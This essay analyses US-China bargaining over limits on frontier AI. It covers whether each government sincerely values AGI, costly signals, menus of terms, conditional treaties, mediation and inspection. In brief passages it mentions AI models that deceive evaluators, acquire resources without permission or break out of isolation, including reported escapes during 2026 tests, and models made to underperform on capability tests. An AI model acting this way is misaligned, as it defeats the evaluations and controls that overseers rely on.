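People close to the security services sound less certain. Li Yan directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security. She writes in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* that nobody can yet know whether large language models will lead to AGI, and she considers this uncertainty an important reason for the two countries to talk. An official could easily feign such uncertainty, but one who wanted to lower American expectations would do better to call AGI a fantasy.

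Some Chinese scientists take very advanced AI seriously. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, collects their warnings in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that nobody would worry about AI causing extinction without believing in transformative AI. That is a fair point about the scientists, but a government can let its scientists voice fears it does not share.

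China's latest AI safety framework is closer to an official view. Zheng (2026) writes in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* that it covers models that acquire resources without permission, deceive their evaluators or break out of isolation. This may mean that Beijing expects systems far more capable than factory software, or the framework may be a response to news that American models had already broken out of isolation during tests in 2026.

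### What would distinguish the three

Several observations would be likelier under one explanation than under the others.

| What to watch | Applications sincerely come first | Hidden AGI aim | No settled view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a large new supply of chips goes | Factories, hospitals and cloud services | A few very large training clusters | Many companies and provinces |
| What officials say at home and abroad | Much the same in both places | More ambition at home | Contradictions at home |
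| Founders who promise AGI | Officials ignore them | Officials fund them and tell them to keep quiet | Some officials fund them and others do not |
| Response to a proposed cap on training | Accepts for modest compensation | Refuses, or raises unrelated objections | Takes a long time to answer |

ChinaTalk's Skeptic says that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but spread them over small clusters, many of them underused. In theory, that was enough for several clusters of 100,000. This suggests either sincere scepticism about AGI or a lack of coordination. A determined government would probably have moved some of the chips, although it might have had to take them from companies and provinces that had already paid for them.

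Founders still talk about AGI in public, and state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, after Tang had declared his interest in superintelligence. This is some evidence against the theory of a hidden aim, since a government trying to hide its interest in AGI would want Tang to be more discreet. Nobody has yet offered Beijing compensation for accepting a cap on training, so the last row remains untested.

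ChinaTalk proposes watching for the government or major investors to concentrate resources while changing their tone in public. But a state hiding its AGI expectations would concentrate resources without changing its tone, so an analyst who waited for both signs would miss the case that worries Washington most.

### Whether anyone has documented concealment

Neither Johnson nor ChinaTalk cites a secret budget, an order to hide an AGI programme, or an official who admits to misleading foreigners. Johnson calls the change in Beijing's strategy quiet, but he reconstructs it from public documents, and a government trying to keep it secret would be unlikely to put "General Artificial Intelligence" in the name of a research institute. His evidence shows that outsiders may have overlooked an aim, but not that Beijing concealed it.

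ChinaTalk's Believer makes the only direct accusation, calling Ding's remark "diplomatic rhetoric" meant to avoid frightening American policymakers. The Believer offers a motive but no evidence that Ding or his colleagues privately thought otherwise. The accusation is hard to refute because any modest statement from Beijing would fit it equally well.

This lack of proof does not show that Beijing is honest, but it would struggle to hide an interest in AGI when provinces advertise AGI competitions to attract companies. It would also have to avoid discouraging the local governments and founders whose work it needed. A small secret programme would be easier to hide, though for now training a frontier model takes more chips than such a programme could easily get.

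### The same test for the United States

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed a strategy early in 2026 to make the American military "AI-first", and said the United States would win the race, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). Trump told the Shenzhen summit in November that AI was the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution. Interfax-Ukraine, citing Fox News, reports that he also called it almost entirely good, but said some bad elements needed careful handling. He rejected any "globalist" regulation.

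Much of this matches what Washington has done. It has accepted no limits on development in its talks with China. A state that meant to trade restraint for concessions might also refuse at first, in order to get more, but it would eventually have to hint at what it wanted in return. Washington has not done so, which suggests that its refusal is sincere. Trump has left himself a little room, however, telling CBS that he was not against guardrails but did not want them to leave the United States second to China, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*.

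The refusal is weaker evidence of what American officials expect from AGI. An official who thinks AGI is a distraction, as Sriram Krishnan does, may still want better models for the army and for American exporters. He would then demand large concessions in return for frontier limits even though he did not expect AGI. A Chinese negotiator who concluded from Trump's speeches that the White House expected machines to surpass people would be wrongly treating enthusiasm for AI in general as a forecast about AGI.

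The American decision to relax export controls on Nvidia's H200 chip also fits poorly with a firm belief that AGI is imminent and the next few years will be decisive. The government may have wanted to keep China dependent on American chips, or Nvidia may have lobbied it successfully. For a time, the United States was willing to sell China advanced chips and China was reluctant to buy them, which would be surprising if both governments were convinced that those chips would soon produce AGI.

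Washington has since tightened its chip controls. In June 2026 it also stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most powerful models, World Journal reports, but it restored their access within weeks. That looks more like a reaction to particular dangers than a consistent plan to keep AGI from foreigners.

Both sides also make flattering claims about who is ahead. In May 2026 Bessent said that the Chinese were "substantially behind us", in an interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Li places the two countries in joint first place. These claims matter in bargaining because a state that thinks it can win has more to lose by accepting limits. A state that wants its rival to accept limits might play down the rival's chances so that it can concede less in return, but Bessent was speaking to an American interviewer and may just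 have been boasting.

#### What companies say and what they spend

The American companies that talk most about AGI also have the most to gain from being believed. OpenAI has warned that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". That date has some basis in China's 2017 plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that when the plan was written, Beijing was mostly interested in narrow uses such as surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. The plan does not contain a timetable for AGI, so OpenAI's warning is not evidence of one.

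Spending is harder to dismiss as salesmanship, because no company would spend hundreds of billions of dollars just to impress regulators. Brookings reports that by early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year. In 2025, ChinaTalk described Alibaba's plan to spend about $52 billion over three years as the largest such investment by a private Chinese company. But the data centres this money pays for also serve customers who want chatbots and coding assistants, so the spending shows that these companies expect a great deal from AI, not necessarily that they expect AGI.

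It also reflects investors' views, which may differ from the government's. If Washington agreed to a cap on training, shareholders would bear much of the immediate loss. They would lobby against the cap, so their expectations could lead the American government to demand more in return for it, even if the president did not share those expectations.

Zheng finds it strange that American companies warn of losing control of AI but keep building it. He does not think this proves they are spreading panic on purpose, but he suspects that safety talk may also strengthen their competitive position. His suspicion is reasonable, though a company that feared AI might still build it because it expected its rivals to. He overlooks OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that it had paused some training for two weeks. Pausing costs money, so it is better evidence of concern than another warning.

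Some Chinese experts apply a similar test to the American government. They argue in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that if Washington were truly worried about frontier AI, it would first regulate its own companies more strictly. This is a good test because the United States can pass such a law without anyone's permission. It works badly on executives such as Amodei, who can ask for regulation but cannot impose it.

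As with China, nobody has documented an official American plan to misstate what AGI is worth. The best evidence of exaggeration is Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", which came from a company rather than the government.

### The "super intelligence" wording

On 22 September 2026 Trump announced that his administration would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. He met Xi in Washington that week and wrote afterwards that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*.

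The White House statement on the summit said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese report that draws on the South China Morning Post. The Chinese list of results mentioned an "AI dialogue", according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*, which cites the state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the difference, said that China respected the American choice of term, that AI was still advancing, and that the parties could seek consensus as it developed.

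Trump's explanation of the term "superintelligence" shows that the White House statement was not a joint forecast of superintelligence in the specialists' sense. When he signed an order on 29 September telling the government to adopt the term, he said that "artificial" implied something fake, whereas this technology was real. CCTV News reported the order but itself kept writing "artificial intelligence". VOA, the American government broadcaster, adopted the new term for ordinary AI. Its *US, China plan AI incident channel* calls Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, an "SI platform".

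The new name is therefore almost worthless as evidence of what Washington expects. A president who thought superintelligence was two years away might have chosen the name, and so might one who thought superintelligence was science fiction but disliked the word "artificial". An analyst who counted mentions of superintelligence in American documents would find a huge increase after September 2026, even if nobody's forecast had changed.

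The Chinese reply is no better as evidence of how much Beijing values AGI. A government that was sincerely sceptical of AGI would see no point in arguing over a label, one that was hiding its expectations would be glad to avoid the subject, and one that was undecided would want to keep its options open. The reply does show that Beijing preferred not to contradict Trump openly after a summit and that it did not adopt his word. When one government announces what both have agreed, it is safer to wait for the other's account.

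The White House's use of "super intelligence" makes ordinary software sound far more advanced than it is, while the Chinese term for AGI can make human-level AI sound ordinary. If the English text of a treaty limited "super intelligence" in the White House's sense, it would apply to every chatbot, but a literal Chinese translation might apply only to machines that do not yet exist. Each government could then sign in good faith and later accuse the other of cheating.

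### Liu Chong's proposal for shared terms

Two days after the foreign ministry's reply, Liu Chong, who directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at CICIR, published an article on how the new dialogue should begin. According to Báo Mới's summary, Liu wants the two countries to agree on what their terms mean before they try to agree on much else. He says they should define how much autonomy makes a model dangerous, which of its actions count as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. He thinks AI changes too fast for a fixed line between safe and unsafe, so he wants the two countries to track the risks and adjust their responses.

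A Liu Chong who worked on arms control at CICIR in 2024 is probably the same man. In *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, Liu (2024) discussed unofficial talks and argued that if Moscow and Washington could establish a framework during the Cold War, China and the United States should be able to do so now. An interest in definitions would be natural for someone with that background, because arms negotiators often spend years deciding what counts as a weapon.

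His reference to stopping training is the most interesting part because it comes close to a limit on frontier AI. Someone who thought more powerful models posed no serious danger would have little reason to discuss when to stop building them. The reference therefore suggests that there is at least some concern about frontier AI within a think tank linked to the security services. It does not show that the ministry agrees with him, since governments often let think tanks suggest ideas that officials can later disown.

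Liu's requests of the Americans are less revealing. He wants their companies to disclose more about their models, most of which are closed to outsiders. China would give up little, because most of its leading models are already open. Neither country would have to share model parameters or change its development policy. Both a sincere sceptic and a concealer could support these terms, the first as sensible risk management and the second as a way to learn about American models without slowing development of its own.

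If the two governments took up Liu's idea, they could build on earlier unofficial work. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since October 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Despite those reports, the two governments described the same summit in different words.

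### How much confidence each country's statements deserve

Beijing's emphasis on applications is fairly likely, perhaps 85%, to reflect its current priorities, since public spending, regulation and the restrictions on imported chips all support it. What the leadership privately expects from AGI is much less certain. A reasonable estimate is a 55% chance that it has no settled view, 30% that it is sincerely sceptical, and 15% that it is convinced and hiding it. The estimated chance of concealment should rise sharply if China gathered its chips into a few very large clusters while the founders of its AI companies stopped talking about AGI.

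These odds would still leave an American negotiator in difficulty. In the earlier example, a sceptical B accepts 20 for its restraint, a convinced B needs 50, and A would offer up to 60. Suppose that an unsettled B is equally likely to end up sceptical or convinced once its officials finish arguing. Offering 20 would then succeed 57.5% of the time and give A an average gain of 23, while offering 50 would guarantee a gain of 10. A would be tempted to make the low offer, which would fail 42.5% of the time. Nearly two-thirds of those failures would come from a B that had hidden nothing and had only just made up its mind.

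It is reasonable to be about 85% confident that the US administration means what it says about leading in AI and refusing global controls, because its actions match its claims on both. The chance that the White House as a whole expects AGI soon is much lower, perhaps 25%, because its advisers disagree and its export policy has wavered. The large AI companies probably expect very powerful systems, given what they are spending. Their claims about Chinese intentions deserve the least trust, since the companies profit if Washington believes them and lose little if the claims are wrong.

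## Ways to reveal valuations or do without them

An American negotiator who cannot tell what China expects from AGI has alternatives to guessing how much to offer. China could make a sacrifice that only a sincere AGI sceptic would make, or the United States could offer a choice of terms and see which China takes. The two countries could also agree on limits that take effect only when AI reaches a certain level, or ask another country to help.

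### Signals that a convinced state would not copy

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two costly signals a leader can use to back up his words. He can sink costs by spending money at the start, as when he mobilises troops. Or he can tie his hands by arranging to suffer later if he breaks his word, usually because voters would punish him. In Fearon's models leaders never bluff with either signal, although he admits that real leaders sometimes do. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, suggests one reason. Mobilising troops costs money but also improves the chance of winning, and in a model that includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. A huge data centre built to prove a government's interest in AGI would likewise cost money but also bring AGI closer.

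Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal is believable only if sending it would disadvantage a dishonest state, though it need not disadvantage an honest one.

Suppose A has not offered any payment, but will impose export controls that cost B 40 if it thinks B is convinced. A sceptical B could not prove its scepticism by giving 30 to an international research fund, because a convinced B would also give 30 to avoid losing 40. It needs to give up something that a convinced state would miss more. Frontier development is the obvious candidate, since it is worth 20 to a sceptical B and 50 to a convinced one. If B closes just over four-fifths of its frontier programme, a convinced B would lose more than the 40 it saved, while a sceptical B would lose only about 16.

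B can therefore prove its scepticism, but only by giving away most of what it might have sold. Proving it is even harder once A starts paying for restraint. If A would offer 50 to a B it thought was convinced, a sceptical B could take the money, give up development worth 20 and accept the controls, ending up 10 worse off. It would prefer that to losing 16, so it would let A go on thinking it was convinced.

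B could do better with an act that hinders only frontier work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to limit how much data can flow in and out of a small group of chips. A group of 128 chips could still run an existing model to answer customers' questions, but it could not efficiently join thousands of others to train a new one. A state that wanted only chatbots and factory software would lose little by modifying its chips this way, but a state that expected AGI soon would be very reluctant to do so unless it had other chips hidden or could quickly reverse the change.

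#### Why scepticism is harder to prove than conviction

Yoder, following the political scientist Andrew Kydd, distinguishes coercive bargaining from reassurance. In coercive bargaining, states know their interests conflict and each tries to look determined, while in reassurance a state tries to show that its aims are compatible with its rival's. Yoder argues that reassurance is usually harder. He is writing about states' goals, but a state that wants to prove it has little interest in AGI faces much the same difficulties.

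A state may be holding back on AI only because it has no choice. China's restraint while chips are scarce is a poor guide to what it would do if they became plentiful. An honest state may also find restraint too dangerous to use as a signal. A government that put the chance of AGI at 10% and dismantled its frontier programme would be in serious trouble if AGI came after all. The motive for an act can also be unclear. Beijing's limits on H200 imports, for example, could reflect doubts about AGI or a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers.

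A state convinced that AGI is coming can prove it more easily, because it can do so by building things it wanted anyway. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds of signal to Fearon's two. A state pays installment costs over time, while it pays reducible costs at once but may recover part of them. A giant training cluster is a reducible cost, and a state that expects AGI will expect to recover more of it. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal could improve credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

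This advantage mostly disappears if B is trying to sell its restraint. Once B accepts frontier limits, it can no longer use the cluster for the purpose that made it worth building, so it wastes about as much money on the cluster whether it is convinced or sceptical. A sceptical B that could raise its price from 20 to 50 by building the cluster would be willing to waste up to 30 on it. A convinced B would not be willing to waste anything, because a payment of 50 only just covers its loss from the limits.

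#### Promises with a penalty attached

A sceptic could also commit itself by depositing a large sum abroad and agreeing to forfeit it if it ever trained a model above a certain size. If it really expected never to want such a model, the deposit would cost it little more than the lost interest.

Patell and Guest identify a weakness in promises like this, which they call the power shift problem. If powerful AI brings enormous economic growth, a sum that is very large today may seem trivial later. If B were convinced, it could pay the deposit, build AGI and accept the loss. Patell and Guest therefore also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which make a feared action difficult or impossible rather than just expensive. For AGI, a state could destroy the equipment it needs for large training runs, which would prevent them at least until it bought more.

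Some evidence suggests that politicians respond to costly signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment in which sunk costs and tied hands both affected how determined a state seemed to members of the Israeli parliament. However, the experiment tested whether a state looked determined, whereas a sceptic wants to look uninterested.

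With AI, states also have to work out who sent a signal. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that private companies lead much of AI development and may not want what their governments want. If OpenAI cancelled a data centre, Chinese analysts would have to work out whether the White House had changed its mind or the company had run short of money. The report recommends that policymakers include costly signals in their exercises with allies and rivals, but warns that signals are sometimes confusing and that openness can conflict with privacy and security. A laboratory that published its best model's design to prove that it was hiding nothing might reassure Beijing but also help criminals.

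### Offering a choice of terms

A can offer B two deals and learn what B expects from its choice, rather than wait for B to prove it. Economists call this screening. Car insurers screen customers by offering a cheap policy that excludes small accidents and an expensive one that covers everything, since careful drivers tend to choose the cheap one.

Suppose A offers 35 for a full limit, which bans any training run larger than today's, or 25 for a half limit, which lets training runs grow slowly. As before, the full limit costs B 20 if B is sceptical and 50 if B is convinced. The half limit costs B 10 if sceptical and 25 if convinced. A values the full limit at 60 and the half limit at 45, because the half limit already prevents the fastest growth.

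| | Full limit for 35 | Half limit for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical B's gain | 35 − 20 = 15 | 25 − 10 = 15 |
| Convinced B's gain | 35 − 50 = −15 | 25 − 25 = 0 |
| A's gain | 60 − 35 = 25 | 45 − 25 = 20 |

The sceptic takes the full limit and the convinced state takes the half limit. The sceptic gains 15 from either option and the convinced state only breaks even, so in practice A would raise both prices a little, and the price of the full limit slightly more. If the two kinds of B are equally likely, A gains 22.5 on average, compared with 20 from the low offer of 20 for a full limit. The menu also always secures some restraint, whereas the low offer failed half the time.

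When B is convinced, a half limit also creates a larger joint gain than a full limit, 20 rather than 10, because B loses 25 from the second half of the restraint while A gains only 15. The half limit would therefore be the better deal for a convinced B even if A knew exactly what B expected.

A has to leave the sceptic a gain of 15 because the sceptic could get that much by taking the half limit. In effect, A pays the sceptic 15 to reveal that it is a sceptic. If A knew which type of B it faced, it could offer a sceptic 20 for the full limit and a convinced B 25 for the half limit, and would gain 30 on average. Because A doesn't know, it still gains 7.5 less than that on average.

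If the chance that B is sceptical is above about 57%, the low offer brings A more on average than the menu. The earlier estimate for China gave a low offer a 57.5% chance of success. At that chance, the low offer would bring A an average of 23 and the menu 22.9, but a government that cared at all about avoiding a failed negotiation would prefer the menu.

#### How A's bargaining can weaken the limits

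A can also save money by making the option meant for a convinced B less attractive to a sceptical B. Suppose A replaces the half limit with a quarter limit, which costs a sceptical B 5 and a convinced B 12.5. A values this limit at 30 and offers 12.5 for it. A sceptical B would now gain only 7.5 by taking the weaker option, so A can cut its payment for the full limit to 27.5. A's average gain rises from 22.5 to 25.

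That saves A money but makes the agreement less effective at slowing AI down. The state that most wants AGI gets the lightest restrictions, and A weakened them mainly to pay the other kind of state less.

#### Why B may be afraid to choose

By taking the half limit, B shows that it expects a lot from AGI. If A responds with even the mildest export controls, a convinced B will make a loss on the half limit. If a convinced B can turn down both options without arousing suspicion, it will do so, and A will get a deal only when B is sceptical. A's average gain then falls to 12.5, less than it would have got from the low offer.

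If A also punishes a refusal, and B would lose more than 15 from the controls, a convinced B will accept the full limit at a loss of 15 to pass as a sceptic. A then gets full restraint at a low price but learns nothing about B, which has much more to gain from breaking the treaty than A realises.

The sceptic has a different reason to fear accepting the full limit, which is that A will then know it costs B only 20 and can offer exactly that at renewal. If the sceptic takes the half limit instead, it can expect to gain another 15 at renewal. With renewal five years away and a discount of 5% a year, that gain is worth about 11.6 today, so A would have to raise its offer for the full limit from 35 to nearly 47 to get the sceptic to reveal itself.

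A could write the renewal price into the treaty and promise not to hold B's choice against B. The price is easy to check, but the promise isn't, because A can always find another justification for new export controls. A also needs a rough idea of B's costs to design the menu. If A assumed that the half limit would cost a convinced B 25 and it actually cost 30, B would reject both options, and A might not know why.

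### Limits that start only when AI becomes powerful enough

A government that calls AGI a fantasy should have little objection to promising to stop if AGI comes within reach. A conditional limit would leave it free to improve its chatbots and robots, and would take effect only after some AI system had passed an agreed capability threshold.

Making the limit conditional removes one excuse for refusing it. Suppose an immediate cap would cost B 15 in lost sales of ordinary AI products, on top of the possible loss of AGI. A sceptical B would then need at least 35 to accept the cap. If B refused 30, A could not tell whether B expected AGI or only wanted to protect those sales. Under a conditional limit, a sceptical B's expected loss is only 20, from a 10% chance of losing 200, so it should accept 30. A convinced B, which puts the chance at 25%, would still need 50.

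A has to pay when B signs. If A promised to pay only when a system crossed the threshold, B would compare the payment with the 200 it would lose at that point. B would give the same answer whether it thought the chance of a crossing was 1% or 90%, so A would learn nothing about B's forecast.

A state's refusal of a conditional limit is some evidence that its professed scepticism is false. The strength of that evidence depends on how many sincere sceptics would also refuse. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be sceptical or convinced. If 70% of sceptical states and 20% of convinced states would accept the terms, a refusal lowers the chance that B is sceptical to 27%. If the terms are so unpleasant that only 40% of sceptical states and 10% of convinced states would accept them, a refusal lowers it only to 40%.

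#### Innocent reasons for refusing

Inspection is the most obvious method. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, include visits to data centres and chip factories, interviews with developers, audits of training records and possibly reviews of computer code. They expect some governments to see such visits as a threat to privacy and sovereignty. A government's willingness to accept inspectors may also depend on how worried it is about AI. A sincere sceptic sees little danger to guard against, so it may object more strongly than a convinced state that fears losing control.

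B may also distrust whoever decides that a system has crossed the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require rigorous oversight of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A network of government AI safety institutes could halt a model's development if the risk was unacceptable. When the paper was written, the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had such institutes or similar bodies. China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. Beijing could reasonably object that most of the institutes judging its models would belong to countries friendly to the United States.

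Scholefield and colleagues point out that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. Each country would then largely be judging itself. An independent council of experts could judge instead, but Finke warns that governments might see this as a limit on their sovereignty, because the council could weigh the risks differently.

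#### Where to put the threshold

A threshold based on computing power is easier to measure than one based on capability, but it is a poor test of whether a state is sceptical about AGI. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ calculations per model. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵, so these rules would affect leading models almost immediately. A sceptical state could therefore object because it wanted good commercial models.

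A capability threshold could be set well above any existing product, but someone has to decide when a system reaches it. Scholefield and colleagues describe the testing of AI models as an immature science, in which rewording a question can significantly change the result. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it fails a test of dangerous abilities, but not necessarily dangerous if it passes. Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would convince policymakers and the public, such as a controlled trial of whether AI could help people without expertise make a biological weapon. A similar approach might work for AGI. The two governments could agree in advance that the limits would start once an AI system had, for example, run a research project for six months without human help.

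Even with a clear test, B's acceptance would not prove that it was sincere. If B privately expected AGI, it might still sign, take the money and arrange for its models to do badly in the tests. Or it might plan to withdraw as soon as the limits took effect, when it would be close to AGI and have more reason to break its promise than at any time since signing.

### Asking a third party to help

*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) cites a count in which third parties mediated about 30% of international crises between 1918 and 1996. Some mediators threaten or reward the two sides. Others propose terms, which could help in talks over limits on frontier AI because each government would trust a mediator's draft more than its rival's. Many only carry information, and it is not obvious why either side should believe them.

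#### Why a neutral mediator may not be believed

After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Haig tried to persuade the Argentine generals in power to withdraw. His envoy told General Galtieri that the British would fight. Galtieri replied that they would not, and Argentina lost the war that followed. In June 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin met President Milosevic in Belgrade. The Russians warned him to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

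Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that Milosevic believed the Russians because they were on his side and would have told him if they had thought NATO was bluffing. Haig sympathised with Britain and would have wanted Argentina to withdraw whether or not Britain was ready to fight, so Argentina gave little weight to his warning, even though it was true. Some scholars doubt that Russia was still on Milosevic's side in 1999, or that the threat of invasion mattered much.

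Kydd's model suggests that neutrality, which Haig considered a mediator's most important quality, would not have helped. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war has a reason to tell each side that the other will fight, because both are then more likely to make concessions.

The same would be true of frontier limits. Suppose Singapore tells A that B is convinced and will not accept less than 50. If Singapore only wants an agreement, it would say this even if it thought B was sceptical, because an offer of 50 always succeeds and an offer of 20 may not. A should therefore ignore the advice. A might believe the same advice from Britain, because Britain is an American ally and would rather the United States offered 20 if 20 were enough.

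A mediator who is good at conveying how much a rival wants may not be good at vouching for its honesty. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) considers mediators who try to persuade two sides that they can trust each other. A mediator who deals with them only once and has no commitment to honesty needs a stake in the issue, moderate views about it and no great fear of conflict. One biased towards either side will be ineffective. Washington might therefore believe Britain about how much China wanted but need a less partisan mediator to tell it whether China would comply.

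#### Why a mediator may have nothing to tell

Kydd assumes that the mediator already knows something about the two sides. Fey and Ramsay ask how it would find out. If a sceptical B knows that Singapore will pass on whatever it hears, B will tell Singapore that it needs 50, just as it would have told Washington. If Singapore keeps everything to itself, B can safely be honest, but its answer won't affect the bargaining.

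Fey and Ramsay prove that a mediator who relies on what the two sides say can achieve only what they could achieve by talking directly, whatever the mediator wants and however often it travels between them. Their proof shows how the two sides can choose at random between several recommendations without a mediator. Each announces a number between 0 and 1, they add the two together, and they keep only the part after the decimal point. If one says 0.7 and the other says 0.6, the result is 0.3, which selects one of the recommendations. Neither side can control the result as long as the other picks its number at random.

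The theorem assumes that either side can reject a settlement, that the mediator cannot reward or punish anyone, and that each side's secret concerns only its own costs. Fey and Ramsay note that other researchers have reached different conclusions when the secret affects both sides, as information about which side would win a war does. Whether AGI is close also affects both sides, so the theorem is a better guide to what Singapore could learn about China's plans for AGI than to what it could learn about China's evidence that AGI is near.

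The historical record gives the theorem some support. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed 688 disputes between states and found that mediators who only passed information between the parties, and had none of their own, made no significant difference to whether a dispute ended. They contrast these mediators with Robert Gates, who went to India and Pakistan in 1990 with American intelligence and the results of war games, which indicated that neither country would gain from a war.

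A mediator in AI talks might bring test results. The British and American safety institutes have jointly evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Britain knows things about American AI that China may not. If China suspected that a generous American offer reflected a secret breakthrough, Britain might be able to say whether there had been one, although China might not believe an American ally. Britain would find it much harder to learn what the Chinese leadership privately thought AGI was worth. Fey and Ramsay say it is hard to imagine a mediator getting independent knowledge of a state's resolve or preferences.

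#### When a government does not know its own price

Mediation looks more useful if the two sides do not yet know what a settlement would be worth to them. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) model a mediator who meets each side in private, helps it gradually discover this value, and proposes the terms. They find that this process always leads to an efficient settlement, which single-step mediation cannot guarantee.

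Mediation could suit China if it has no settled view of AGI. A mediator could ask Chinese ministries what they would lose under a particular cap before anyone had committed to an answer, and then return with a revised proposal. But officials who work out what they would lose can also learn to hide it, and a mediator cannot easily tell a ministry that is still thinking from one that is stalling.

### What inspectors can and cannot find out

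Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns what states do. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods for detecting forbidden training runs and data centres. Satellites could look for heat from hidden computers, and customs records could show where chips were going. Scher and Thiergart consider how a state could prove where its chips are, that it is not using them for a large training run, and that the model it submits for testing is the one it uses. They think many agreements could probably be verified, but only with strong political support, and most of their methods need years of development first. Training spread across many small sites would be especially hard to detect.

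None of these methods would show how much a state values AGI. An inspector counting chips could not tell a sceptical B from a convinced B if both obeyed a cap. Discovery of a secret training cluster would be good evidence that B badly wanted advanced AI, but finding nothing would be much weaker evidence of scepticism, because a convinced B that had received 55 for its restraint would also have a reason to comply.

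Interviews come closest to revealing beliefs. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews with staff and whistleblower protections to help confirm many kinds of claims about models and their development. An engineer might mention that everyone in her laboratory expects AGI within three years, but she would probably not know whether the country's leaders agreed.

For much of an agreement's life, A can manage without knowing B's expectations. If A pays 55 and inspectors confirm that B has stopped, A gets the restraint it paid for whether B thinks AGI is three years away or impossible. B's expectations matter again as the agreement nears its end. Finke notes that developers who are confident a cap will lapse could spend the remaining time preparing for faster work afterwards. They might collect data, improve their algorithms and plan new data centres. None of this would break the rules, so inspectors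 would correctly report that B had complied.
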